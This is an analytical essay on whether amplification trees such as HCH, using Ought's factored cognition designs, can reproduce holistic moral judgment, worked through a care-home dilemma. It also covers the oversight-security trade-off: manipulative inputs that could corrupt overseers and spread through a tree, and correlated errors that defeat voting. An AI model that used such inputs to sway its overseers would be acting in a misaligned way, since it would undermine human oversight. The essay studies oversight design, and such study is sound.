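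He still reported that when people propose tasks that look impossible to split and he suggests ways to split them, it seems very hard to get stuck. This is weak evidence about ethics, because everyone involved can see the whole task. Dai knew about the second reading from the start.

Defenders can respond by having a node try several framings and compare the results. Saunders proposed that a node could run a query several times in parallel with different approaches. *Amplification Discussion Notes*, a record of an online chat between Christiano, Dai and two others, contains a more detailed version. When asked how a tree could work with concepts its members lack, Christiano suggested searching through many candidates and testing each one. To find a useful notion of an elegant proof, for instance, you would check how well a candidate separates promising lines of inquiry from hopeless ones,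 what else you would infer from calling a proof elegant, and whether you are happy with that.

The adviser could test framings in the same way, by applying "weigh the promise" and "interpret the promise" each to a dozen cases where the adviser is already sure of the right answer. The adviser can then ask what else each framing implies. For example, if every promise needs interpreting, people can escape any promise that becomes inconvenient by finding a new meaning for it.

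This assumes that the person at the node recognises the better framing when the results are side by side. The adviser needs moral judgment to compare two whole verdicts, whereas the program in the network puzzle only had to compare two distances.

It also assumes that the helpers differ. Dai asked what would happen if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about some concept, and Saunders agreed that running the query again with a different random seed would not help. Moral blind spots are often shared in the same way. If nobody in a society thinks that the earlier wishes of people with dementia count, a tree made of members of that society could try a hundred framings without trying one in which those wishes count.

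Sometimes two acceptable framings lead to different verdicts, and there is no mistake to find. Zhu's FAQ acknowledges that people may be so flexible about what reasoning they accept that an honest assistant could lead them to almost any conclusion by steps they approve of. If the adviser would accept either framing of the promise, the one that comes up first determines where the father lives. Trying both at least lets the adviser see that the verdict depends on the framing.

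### Bad framings further down the tree

A framing chosen near the top of the tree controls everything below it. In an example from Zhu's FAQ, an operator wants YouTube to earn more revenue. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the number is for, competently raises it by counting each view three times. In the care-home tree, a node might ask how great the danger to the father is, and fifty nodes below it might then carefully estimate a danger that he had already accepted.

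Some of these errors come from wording. In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano considered a tree that asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The second question treats a guess about the values as settled, and he called it "just not a good question to be asking". He preferred to ask what to do given that this is his best guess about the user's values, because a helper can then recommend that someone check the guess. Similarly, "Which option best prevents neglect?" assumes the father's motive, while "We think he was afraid of neglect, so what should she do?" lets a helper answer that she should first find out whether he was.

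Wording can't correct a wrong framing, so a tree also needs some way to revise. One option, which Ought calls persistence, is to keep the notes at every node open after the node has answered so that later workers can improve them. When someone rewrites a question, the system marks the answers that depended on it as stale, and others redo them. Once the adviser learns the father's reason, "How great is the danger?" can become "How great is the danger to other people?", and the work below it starts again. Noticing the need for a change is hard for the person at the node, who sees one set of notes and may find the question sensible even though it is wrong for the case.

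Ought's other option, reflection, turns the whole tree into a record that nodes can examine, because a failure can go unnoticed when every worker acts sensibly but nobody sees the whole. Ought also describes a problem with this option. The system could repair its own mistakes if workers who each see a small portion could reason well about something as large as the tree, but it may be unable to do that kind of reasoning.

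According to Zhu, Christiano also wants to train assistants to check with the person they work for whenever they are unsure what that person would approve of. But the helper who reads that a man with dementia leaves the gas on has no doubts, so this training would not lead it to check.

The remaining option is to correct mistakes after they happen. Dai asked how anyone could find the faulty step in an enormous tree when a customer sends back a bad translation. Christiano did not expect to find it. He would add the case to a store of experience that later decisions could draw on. This works in ethics only if someone notices that a verdict was wrong, but the daughter may never learn whether keeping her father at home would have been worse.

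## Giving every node the context of the case

The helper with the gas question had no doubts because it did not know that the father had accepted the danger. An obvious remedy is to let the helper find this out. Defenders who propose this treat holism as a problem of missing information. If the weight of a danger depends on the rest of the case, then whoever weighs the danger should be able to read the rest.

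This reply accepts Dancy's holism but claims that a helper who knows every feature that affects a consideration can judge it as well as H could, and that a node can find those features in the time it has. If both claims hold, separate helpers can correctly judge the promise, the danger and the burden on the daughter, and premise 3 of the objection fails. H still has to combine the answers, but each one now takes this father's circumstances into account. For example, "The danger to him counts for little, because he chose it" is much more useful to H than an answer that the danger is "very great".

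### What a stripped-down question leaves out

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured how much a single detail changes people's moral choices. They started from dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to achieve some good, and wrote versions that each change one detail. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

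| Version | What changes in the hostage dilemma | Average shift towards breaking the rule, all survey dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The hostages are your own family | 0.122 |
| Emotional | Their screams and pleas come through on a recording | 0.105 |
| Consequence | The text adds that killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes | 0.083 |

In the survey, 132 people judged 20 dilemmas. Each person saw one version of each dilemma, either the plain one or one of the three variants, and chose whether to keep or break the rule, so roughly 33 people judged each version. The shift is the share of people who chose to break the rule in the variant minus the share who chose to break it in the plain version. A shift of 0.122 means that about 12 more people in every 100 chose to break the rule.

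Suppose a node receives the hostage question without the detail that the hostages are the questioner's family. If it answers as people answer the plain version, at least one person in eight who learned the missing fact would give a different answer. Across the full set of dilemmas, the plain versions averaged 36 words, the relational versions 38, and the emotional versions 49. The relational versions had the largest effect on people's answers, so someone shortening a case for a helper could easily cut its most important detail and save only two words.

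These figures don't prove Dancy right, because a family tie may add a new reason to save the hostages and leave the reasons against killing as strong as before, which Ross could accept. They also don't show that the people who changed their minds judged better. The sample was narrow, with 86% of participants from European backgrounds and about seven in ten under 35. Each version changes only one detail, so we don't know what happens when several change together. Adding the three shifts to get 0.31 would commit what Kagan calls the additive fallacy.

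The study also tests the claim that an informed helper judges as well as H, because in a working system most helpers are models. Sauter and Schirmer gave a larger set of dilemmas to 22 language models, the newest from late 2025. Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. But on average they responded most to consequences and least to relationships, the reverse of the human order. Models that agreed with people on the plain dilemmas also did not always respond to context as people did. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, leaned the same way as people on 65% of the plain dilemmas, but the correlation between its relational shifts and people's was 0.28. The same correlation for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.09.

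A model can have every fact that a person has and still respond to the facts differently. To meet the holist's demand, the helper must also give each detail the importance that H would give it. Distillation might teach X to do this if the training cases vary such details often enough for X to learn how H treats them.

### Notes, pointers and follow-up messages

The care-home case gets harder if the daughter has a box of her father's letters, say 200 of them, written over thirty years and totaling 80,000 words. The adviser can't copy them into every subquestion, but Ought's taxonomy describes several devices that would let helpers use them.

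Every node has a *workspace*, a page that holds its question, its subquestions, the replies and any notes. Another worker can continue from the page later. The visible part of the page has a fixed maximum size, so the letters won't fit there either.

A *pointer*, a type of reference used in meta-execution, gets round this limit. The adviser asks "How great is the danger, given [the father's letters]?" and the system stores the bracketed letters separately. The helper reads "How great is the danger, given #1?" and decides whether to open #1. Ought's examples are sorting a list of a million items, which nobody could put in one message, and reading a book a few sentences at a time. The letters could be handled like the book, so that opening a pointer shows one letter and a pointer to the next.

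*Follow-up messages* let a node return to an earlier helper. Each reply comes with a label for the helper's state at that point, such as @2. After learning that the father knew the danger, the adviser can write to @2: "He accepted this risk. Does your answer change?" The helper can then separate the danger to the father from the danger to the neighbours. Nodes can also include these labels in messages, so the adviser could connect the promise helper with the gas helper. The two could then work out together how the father's attitude to danger affects the meaning of the promise, a kind of interaction that separate answers miss.

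*Reflection*, the record of the tree that helps nodes find mistakes, can also supply context. If it covers the nodes above as well as those below, a helper can look up why someone asked its question. In Ought's example, a helper who doesn't know which unit of measurement is most useful starts a small inquiry into the earlier workspaces instead of writing back to ask. The gas helper could trace its question up to the daughter's and learn that the case involves a promise. But it would have to think to look, and it would find only what earlier nodes had written down.

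### Weak and strong HCH

Weak HCH, which allows only questions and answers, lacks most of these devices. The adviser can still pass on context by writing "he accepted the danger" into the question about the gas, but a helper then learns only the facts of the case that its parent has read, judged relevant and had time to write out. In strong HCH, the adviser can pass on a whole box of letters without reading them.

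*Paul's research agenda FAQ* says that most people take "HCH" to mean the weak form, but that Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. It also points out that if the nodes can read and write a shared memory, they can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the tree's structure no longer limits what they can work out.

The FAQ applies this to building a rocket with copies of a person who doesn't know calculus. A weak tree would struggle because each copy starts from nothing. In a strong tree, the copies could build up the necessary mathematics in the shared memory, each contributing to it much as an ant contributes to the work of a colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

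Defenders have a similar reason to prefer the strong form in ethics, where a case's history can be too long for a single message. But the comparison with ants will worry a holist, because a colony can build a nest that no ant has ever pictured, while the holist thinks somebody has to picture the whole moral case to judge it. Shared memory allows a node to form that picture but doesn't ensure that any node will.

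Letting workers write to shared memory also has a drawback. Ought prefers stored material that nobody can alter, because each worker then has a clear job, which is to return whatever is most helpful to the node that asked. If workers can change material that distant nodes rely on, it is less clear what each worker should do. A hasty note that the father "was only afraid of neglect" could reach every helper on the case, though none of them had any part in writing it.

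### Long messages for judgment, short ones for safety

So far the argument has assumed more context is better, but designers of amplification also have a strong reason to limit what a node reads. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes high-bandwidth overseers, who could spend up to a day on the father's letters. It also describes low-bandwidth overseers, who are limited to 10 to 38 words and could not read even one of the letters, though they can pass material on without looking at it. A message that short carries about as much information as 5 to 20 random letters of the alphabet, or a greyscale image of 6 to 24 pixels.

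The tight limit guards against messages that corrupt their readers. A long text has room for a misleading argument or a threat, which may come from someone hostile or arise by chance. A node swayed by it can pass it on to other nodes.

Large trees make this worse. Suppose that one long message in 10,000 would mislead its reader, and that 10,101 nodes, the number in Ought's example of assistants with assistants, each read a different one. The chance that at least one node goes wrong is

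1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,101 ≈ 0.64

Having several nodes read the same message and vote reduces random errors. If each copy is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But the nodes are copies of one person, so an argument that fools one of them will probably fool them all. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* therefore treats these as separate problems. Christiano uses "reliability amplification" for reducing random errors and "security amplification" for reducing the number of inputs that make the whole team malfunction.

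Checking every short message in advance is feasible. At 30 seconds each, 10⁸ messages would take about 400 working years, which a few hundred people could finish in a year or two, though no workforce could check 10³⁰. But if people have recorded an overseer's response to every permitted message, they have in effect written a lookup table that could replace the overseer. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table working together could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

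Holists have good reason to doubt it for ethics. The plain dilemmas in Sauter and Schirmer's study averaged 36 words, and the two options added about 15 more. Even these bare cases, which leave out the family ties and the screams, exceed the 38 words that Christiano thought probably unsafe. Suppose one of the father's letters contains the sentence "I would sooner go early, in my own kitchen." Its nine words would fit within a ten-word limit, but a node that read only that sentence could not tell whether he meant dying, moving out or eating dinner early. The rest of the letter, about his brother's last year in a care home, settles the meaning.

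A low-bandwidth tree might recover that meaning through questions about the neighbouring sentences, one at a time. Christiano's best evidence that this can work comes from images. In a passage that *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes, he describes playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture contains. One debater might argue that it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meet at a certain angle at the edge of an ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images.

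Three rounds of a game are weak evidence even for images, and the comparison favours the defender because everyone agrees on the colour of a pixel, whatever the picture shows. A holist denies that moral cases have parts like this, since "he promised" and "he chose the risk" may each count differently once the reader knows more. The defender could answer that an opposing debater would point out whatever else matters, but that again requires someone who can see the whole case.

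Dai describes the resulting dilemma in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* A system that learns from people in large chunks risks corrupting them and then learning from corrupted people, but one that learns in small chunks doesn't get all the information it needs. Christiano had suggested that a tree that loses some ability by working in small pieces could compensate by consulting outside sources, including human experts. Dai objects that the same dilemma applies to those experts, who also have to read something before they can help. In the care-home case, a priest or a geriatric nurse would need the father's story, and the system would have to decide how much of it to send.

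No limit on length will settle whether added text is context or manipulation. The study's emotional versions describe the suffering more vividly but leave the options and outcomes unchanged, and they still shifted people's answers by about ten percentage points. To someone worried about security, the added description looks like text that pushes readers without telling them anything new. A holist can reply that people who read about the screams understand better what is at stake. Changing "a group of hostages" to "your family" also takes only two words, which would fit within any limit.

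People sometimes defend amplification by switching between the two versions. They explain how a node could judge a moral case by describing a sensible adviser with a day to read the file, but when asked what happens if something in the file corrupts the adviser's judgment, they describe nodes that read ten words at a time. Saunders warns against counting evidence for one version in favour of the other. The warning matters especially here because only the less secure version meets the demand for context.

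A commenter under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* expected trees with rich inputs to be competent but possibly untrustworthy, and trees with very restricted inputs to be trustworthy but possibly incompetent. The commenter was unsure whether some intermediate setting would be competent and trustworthy enough. According to Saunders, Christiano also thought it possible to keep high-bandwidth overseers, even if they were vulnerable, and make the trained model robust by other means. High-bandwidth oversight might also work as a stopgap for a limited range of tasks.

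Designers could also set the limit according to the source. The father wrote his letters decades ago, with no idea that an AI system would read them, so they are unlikely to contain a message aimed at its nodes. A ten-page account of gas explosions from a nephew who hopes to inherit the house deserves more suspicion. This policy seems sensible, although old, sincere letters can also mislead.

### Reading time

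Security aside, a node has to spend time reading. The table compares ten helpers who have 15 minutes each with one person who has all 150 minutes, assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Length of the case | Reading time | Thinking time, ten helpers together | Thinking time, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 words | 1 minute | 140 minutes | 149 minutes |
| 1,200 words | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 145 minutes |
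| 2,400 words | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 140 minutes |
| 3,600 words | 15 minutes | None | 135 minutes |

When the case fits on a page, every node can read it in very little time, and the reply works well. The father's letters would take one reader about five and a half hours. A node with a full working day could read them all and have a couple of hours left to think. If each node had only 15 minutes, it would take 23 of them to read all the letters, and none would have time to consider what it had read.

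In practice, the helpers have to divide up the reading and report back, so the adviser is again judging from other people's summaries. Pointers make this better than an ordinary chain of summaries, because a helper can return "bitter about how the home treated his brother" with a pointer to the letter, and the adviser can open the original. The adviser can still recover details the summaries omit, as long as some helper marks the right passage.

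### Knowing what to look up

A helper who reads nine of the letters needs to recognise that the remark about the kitchen matters. If the adviser asks for anything about promises or care homes, the helper will report the father's anger at the home. The remark mentions neither promises nor homes, and the helper may take it for a figure of speech. But the anger suggests that the father feared neglect, in which case a good home might honour the promise, while the remark suggests that he would refuse any home. The adviser could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate report.

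Asking about method first would help, since a helper might suggest looking for anything he wrote about how he wanted to die. But in Ought's scheme a node has a limited budget of calls and sets how much of it each subquestion may use, so the adviser must decide how much to allot to the letters before knowing whether they contain anything important. For most families' letters, the right amount would be small.

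The second claim of the reply therefore remains in doubt, even though the helpers can open anything. Access to a fact helps a node only if the node suspects that the fact exists and matters. The same problem arises in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, where Christiano sketched a conditional format for describing someone's values. The parts of such a description point to large stores of facts and of conditions that would change the answer. A reader can reach all the context but still has to judge which stores to open.

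### Thoughts that nobody writes down

Someone who has spent ten minutes with the letters also knows things that are not in the notes, such as that the father sounded resigned in later years, or that he joked when he was frightened. Ought faces this problem because real people can't pause mid-thought and resume later from a saved state. Follow-up messages to @2 would have to go to another worker, who reads the first worker's workspace and tries to carry on. Ought accepts losing whatever the first worker had in mind but did not write down, and relies on the notes to give each new worker a roughly similar understanding.

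The same thing can happen at the top of the tree. Ought considers three ways to handle the adviser's 15-minute limit while the adviser waits for an answer. If the clock stops, the adviser gets extra time to think, which breaks the limit that the project is meant to test. If the adviser has to write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, the adviser can't judge them in light of the case. Ought prefers the third option, in which a new worker takes over after each subquestion, provided that workers can leave notes.

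That choice weakens the defence that one person sees the whole case and treats the subanswers as advice. The worker who writes the final verdict may know the daughter's story only from a page of notes. The problem is worse if workers can overwrite the page, because the last of them sees only the current version. That worker would not know if an earlier adviser had deleted a doubt about the father's motive after finding one reassuring letter.

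A system can save a software helper's state exactly and restore it any number of times, so Ought's concession about human workers applies much less to software helpers. The difficulty remains for the people whose behaviour the model learns from, at least if they work in relays. A model trained on their work learns to judge from notes, so it may not learn to notice what the notes leave out.

### What is left to divide

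If every helper reads the whole case, the promise helper can report how the promise counts for this father, given the gas, the letters and the daughter's exhaustion. But to do that well, the helper has to consider everything that bears on the verdict, and could probably give the verdict too. The helpers are then each judging the whole case more than dividing up the work.

A panel of ten is more likely than a single reader to find the remark about the kitchen in the letters, and a helper who concentrates on the neighbours may notice something the others miss. A holist has no reason to object, since people often ask friends who know the whole story for a second opinion. However, copies of one person share that person's blind spots, so a panel of them adds less than a panel of different people.

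Strong HCH can answer a moral question without splitting it into parts. Once X judges better than H, and H can return to the same copy as often as necessary, H could hand over the entire question and keep asking that copy to think further, which might produce an excellent answer.

Defenders can accept this result, because amplification requires only that the team do better than one copy, and a panel of well-informed helpers may do that. But at least for ethics, they have to give up Ought's stronger hypothesis that small, mostly context-free contributions are enough. Splitting a question into parts was also supposed to let a team handle material that no member could take in alone, which is impossible if every member has to take in the whole case.

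## Whether a tree of short thinkers can match one long reflection

A team can also leave the case whole and divide up the time. One copy of H thinks about the daughter's question for 15 minutes, writes down its progress, and passes the case and the notes to a fresh copy, who does the same. After enough hand-offs, the last copy should reach the verdict that one person would reach after a year of thought. Every copy knows about the gas when judging the promise, so premise 1 of the holism objection, that separate helpers judge separate parts, doesn't apply.

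Zhu uses the emulation argument in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* to show how much even a weak HCH could do. If a tree can emulate one person thinking for a long time, it can emulate a team of such people, and then a team of teams, until it matches the intellectual output of an economy as large as that of the United States.

### Computation, imitation and knowledge

It is easy to confuse the emulation claim with two other claims about what trees can do.

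Ought argues that a tree with pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can run any program that a computer can run, because its nodes could operate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape according to a fixed table of rules. Each node carries out one step. It reads the symbol at the current position, looks up the rule, writes a new symbol and passes on a pointer to the next position, without seeing the rest of the tape.

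A tree of short thinkers is computationally universal, so it can run a program for good moral judgment if one exists. A clerk with a pencil and enough paper could run it too, without understanding the case. But universality doesn't help with finding the program, which is the hard part. Among the open problems in Christiano's agenda, Zhu lists whether people can safely decompose every task they care about without in effect building an AI system "out of human transistors". A tree whose members ran a moral program without understanding the case would be such a system, and the quality of its verdicts would depend almost entirely on the program.

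The emulation claim, which is narrower, is that a tree can imitate one particular thinker, H, over a long period. This is the claim that would answer the holist, because the moral judgment would then come from a sensible person who has the whole case in view.

Christiano defines ascription universality in *Towards formalizing universality*. A tree has this property if it knows at least as much as any simple enough computation can be said to believe. He finds out what a question-answering system believes by asking it. For other computations, he accepts any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from their behaviour, so a chess program might count as believing that a pawn is worth three moves.

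He then needs a test for whose beliefs are better. Write 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for two sets of expectations about uncertain quantities, and 𝔼 for the expectations of an observer who compares them. For that observer, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if the observer still trusts 𝔼¹ after learning about both. For example, if the observer learns that 𝔼¹ puts the chance of a gas explosion within a year at 2% and 𝔼² puts it at 10%, the observer settles on 2%. A family of systems A[C], in which A may use more resources when C is more complex, is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates all the beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to C.

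If C is H thinking about the father's case for a year, a tree that dominated C would have everything of value in that reflection, however the tree split the work. That would fully answer the holist, but a defender can't easily establish dominance because it depends on the observer. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his own perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. So a holist who thinks the tree has missed something in the case will deny that it dominates her own judgment.

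Christiano's sketch of how HCH might achieve universality also depends on a record of questions with known answers. HCH can come to trust another program's assumptions by checking that they make the record likely, and can then follow the program's deductions itself. In ethics, the nearest thing to such a record is H's own verdicts on clear cases. Christiano adds that none of the practical versions he lists is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. He also thinks strict limits on what a node reads would violate universality, because people have some know-how they can use only when they see large inputs.

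### The emulation argument in five premises

Ought writes H(x, n, notes) for a worker who receives a task x, the number n of workers still to come, and the notes so far. Three workers in a row look like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first, starting from a blank page ("init") and a count of two workers still to come. The next worker reads its notes and improves them. The last worker's count is zero, so it writes the answer.

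To get from this formula to a reply to the holist, a defender needs five premises:

1. A long reflection consists of many short periods of thinking.
2. Whatever one period contributes to the next can go into written notes.
3. A fresh copy of H who reads the notes goes on as the original H would have.
4. The people at the nodes choose to work in this way.
5. The verdict that H would reach after long reflection has moral authority.

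The defender concludes that a tree can reach a verdict with moral authority although no node thinks for more than 15 minutes.

A tree with four layers of helpers can cover the 8,000 quarter-hours in a working year of 2,000 hours. A node can send the case to ten helpers one after another, giving each the notes of the one before, and each helper can do the same with ten of its own. Four layers of this provide 10,000 quarter-hours. Training could also shorten the chain. If X learned to do in one step what ten helpers do in a row, ten copies of the improved X would cover a hundred quarter-hours, and four rounds would cover 10,000, provided that distillation lost nothing.

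One reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* objected that the arrangement only gives you the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. A defender of the emulation argument would accept this, because the tree is meant to produce the answer Hugh would reach unaided after a year, or a thousand years.

### Cutting reflection into quarter-hours

Long reflection happens in separate sessions. Anyone who thinks about a problem for a year also sleeps and goes to work, and often returns to it with little more than a memory and some notes.

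Fifteen minutes is very short, though, and each copy spends some of it reading and writing. If each copy reads for five minutes, thinks for five and writes for five, 8,000 periods contain only about 670 hours of thinking, and reaching 2,000 hours takes 24,000 periods. Reading at 240 words a minute, each copy also starts from 1,200 words about everything its predecessors did, plus whatever it has time to look up.

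Some thoughts take longer than any single copy has. If it takes an hour to work through why a promise made out of fear might bind less than one made out of love, a copy with less time can follow only part of the reasoning and must take the rest on trust. Longer periods ease this problem and reduce the number of hand-offs, to only 250 in a working year of eight-hour days. But a node that reads all day is a high-bandwidth overseer, and the long inputs such overseers take are the hardest to make safe.

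### What the notes leave out

Notes can hold the father's history, the arguments so far and a list of things to check, but they are much worse at passing on skill. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano suggested that a large tree of people with one day each could get a long way in physics. A reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would do with their days. Christiano did not answer in the thread. Someone who reads the rules of calculus in a predecessor's notes may still be unable to use them by the end of the day. Moral skills, such as telling when a frightened man is joking, are at least as hard to write down.

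Long reflection also changes what a person notices. Suppose the adviser first takes the father's remark about dying early in his own kitchen for stubbornness. After months of rereading the letters, the adviser sees it as a settled wish, consistent with how the father had always lived. The adviser can write "I now think he meant it" in the notes, but a fresh copy who reads that sentence gets the conclusion without the change in perception that led to it.

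A defender can reply that the notes could record how the adviser reached a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. If four letters changed the adviser's mind, the notes can list them, and a successor who reads them in the same order will probably change their mind too. This works for one or two changes of mind. But if each takes two minutes to go through again, seven take up nearly the whole period, and a year of serious thought about a hard case should produce more than seven.

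The defender can also argue that nobody has to relive the experience behind a conclusion to use it, just as judges rely on earlier rulings without hearing the witnesses again. This is a good reply when the written conclusion is complete, but conclusions about moral cases often have conditions that nobody thought to state. Suppose it turns out that a neighbour's baby sleeps on the other side of the kitchen wall. Someone who had come to understand the father over several months might know at once that he would have given up the kitchen rather than endanger a child, while someone who had only read "he meant it" might not.

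The copies are also likely to omit the same things, because they are all the same person. If H doesn't think a letter's tone is worth recording, none of the 8,000 copies will record it, and no later copy can notice the gap by comparing notes.

Software copies could resume from a saved state instead of using notes. The emulation then works almost by definition, because a single model is thinking for a year. But the designers lose the benefits they wanted from short-lived nodes. A person can demonstrate a 15-minute step as a training example, which is hard to do for a year of thought, and a fresh start limits how far one corrupting input can spread.

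### Fresh copies and changes of character

Even with perfect notes, the copy who starts period 8,000 has the same temperament as the one who started period 1. A real adviser who spent a year on the daughter's question might become more patient with old people, or more cynical about families, and this would affect the last month's judgments. If the notes carry over only information, the tree shows what the present H would conclude from a year's worth of notes, which may differ from what H would conclude after living through the year.

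This is a serious loss for a holist who thinks good moral judgment comes from long experience. The people whose judgment we trust most have usually been changed by what they have seen, and they could not have gained that judgment by reading a summary of it.

The difference can also count in the tree's favour. Fresh copies don't get tired, bored or obsessed with a pet theory, and they have no year of work to defend. Someone who has spent months arguing that the father must stay at home may be slow to see that he should move, while a copy reading the argument for the first time can say that it is bad.

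The tree can also judge a good conclusion to be bad. The considerations that made the first copy doubt the conclusion will make later copies doubt it too, and each may spend part of its 15 minutes reopening the matter. If it takes an hour to see the answer, the copies can't all see it for themselves, so they have to either repeat earlier work or rely on notes they can't check.

The defender faces an awkward choice about how much the copies should change. If long reflection gets its authority from making H wiser, then copies who stay the same miss the valuable part. If its authority comes from being H's own judgment, with more time and fewer mistakes, then copies who stay the same are an advantage, and the defender should admit that the tree is meant to improve on a year of real thinking by leaving some of it out.

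### Whether the nodes would work this way

The emulation argument describes what the people in a tree could do, but HCH is defined by what Hugh would do with the machine, which may be different. Given the daughter's question, he may answer it himself after 15 minutes or split it into a promise, a danger and a cost. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* says only that H "might" make some progress and then ask another H to continue.

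Designers can give instructions, and Ought's formula already includes a useful one, since each worker can tell from the number n whether to finish or to prepare notes for someone else. But designers have a reason not to insist on this method, because the copies work in sequence and a year of reflection by people takes at least a year. Working in sequence saves time only if the copies are faster than people, and a hundred helpers working at once would be quicker still. A company that trains X on the cheapest records would get the ordinary kind of split, with all its problems for the holist.

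The trained system, X, also doesn't automatically inherit the method, since it doesn't have to reason the way the team did. Zhu was still unsure in what sense an HCH would approve of its thinking. So even if an ideal Hugh would pass the case along for a year, someone would have to check that X gives the answers such a chain would give.

Yudkowsky's overall complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* was that he could see no consistent way to set all the variables so that the whole scheme works. The emulation argument gives that complaint some support. Handing off work faithfully requires long notes, which conflicts with the short messages needed for security. Reproducing one person's thinking also requires sequential work, but a competitive system needs to work in parallel.

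### Errors over thousands of hand-offs

Ought notes that the more calls a scheme makes, the more likely one of them is to fail. The table shows the effect over 8,000 hand-offs at illustrative loss rates, assuming no loss is repaired.

| Chance that a hand-off loses something vital | Chance that a year's chain loses nothing vital |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92% |
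| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

At a loss rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 3 runs in 10,000 survive. A defender therefore needs a way to repair errors, usually repetition. If voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, increasing their number from three to five raises the majority's accuracy from 90% to 94%.

Repetition can work extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a small language model, which saw only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. For each move, the system went on sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every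 other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival, the chance that the right answer wins by a margin of k is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The system made all the moves without an error. By this formula, a two-vote lead cuts the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million, which moves the chain from the first row of the table to the last.

The puzzle suits the method because a few numbers completely describe the position of the disks, so the notes leave nothing out. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, because they were testing whether models can execute a plan, not whether they can find one. Each move had one right answer, so the system could count votes by exact match. But five advisers who each write a good page of notes on the father's case will write five different pages, and deciding which pages agree takes judgment about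 the case.

The formula also assumes independent errors. In a test on 10,000 of the puzzle's moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, so its mistakes were mostly random. But in the full run, it got some moves wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding overlong and badly formatted replies removed many of these repeated errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

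Shared errors limit how much voting can help. Suppose that in one case out of ten all copies have the same blind spot and err together, and that in the other nine each is independently right 89% of the time. Each copy is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right 89% of the time instead of 94%, and no number of copies gets past 90%. Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) proves that shared causes of error keep a majority vote's error rate above a fixed positive minimum whenever they can make voters more likely to be wrong than right. Voting makes matters worse when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If only 40% of copies would see why the father's remark matters, a majority of five sees it only 32% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models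 and finds the same limit, with some error left however large the committee.

Measurements on current systems suggest that shared errors are common:

- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, about 5%, so no vote among them could be right more than 95% of the time. A model based on how often pairs of them failed together predicted only about 2%. Models from the same provider also shared more errors.
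- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap was larger among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers legal questions, which are closer to ethics. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

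Copies of one person should overlap even more than these different models do. Chen also found that a varied group of models does better than repeated samples from one model of similar quality.

Chen's ceiling on voting applies when the group has to return one of its members' answers, but a chain of workers who build on one another's notes can end with an answer that none of them would have given at the start. Checking answers can also do more than counting votes. Aksu shows that a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An answer that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and a checker who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. In the father's case, one copy who happens to find the kitchen remark can show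 it to the others, who may recognise its importance even though they would never have found it. However, a checker who shares the first copy's blind spot accepts the wrong answer as readily as the right one, so its acceptance leaves the odds unchanged.

If the tree only has to match H's long reflection, a blind spot that H would have kept for the whole year doesn't count as an error, because the tree and H make the same mistake. The remaining errors are slips, which repetition removes well, and systematic omissions from the notes, which it can't remove. Blind spots become a problem when the defender also claims that the verdict is right.

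### How far enough time would take H

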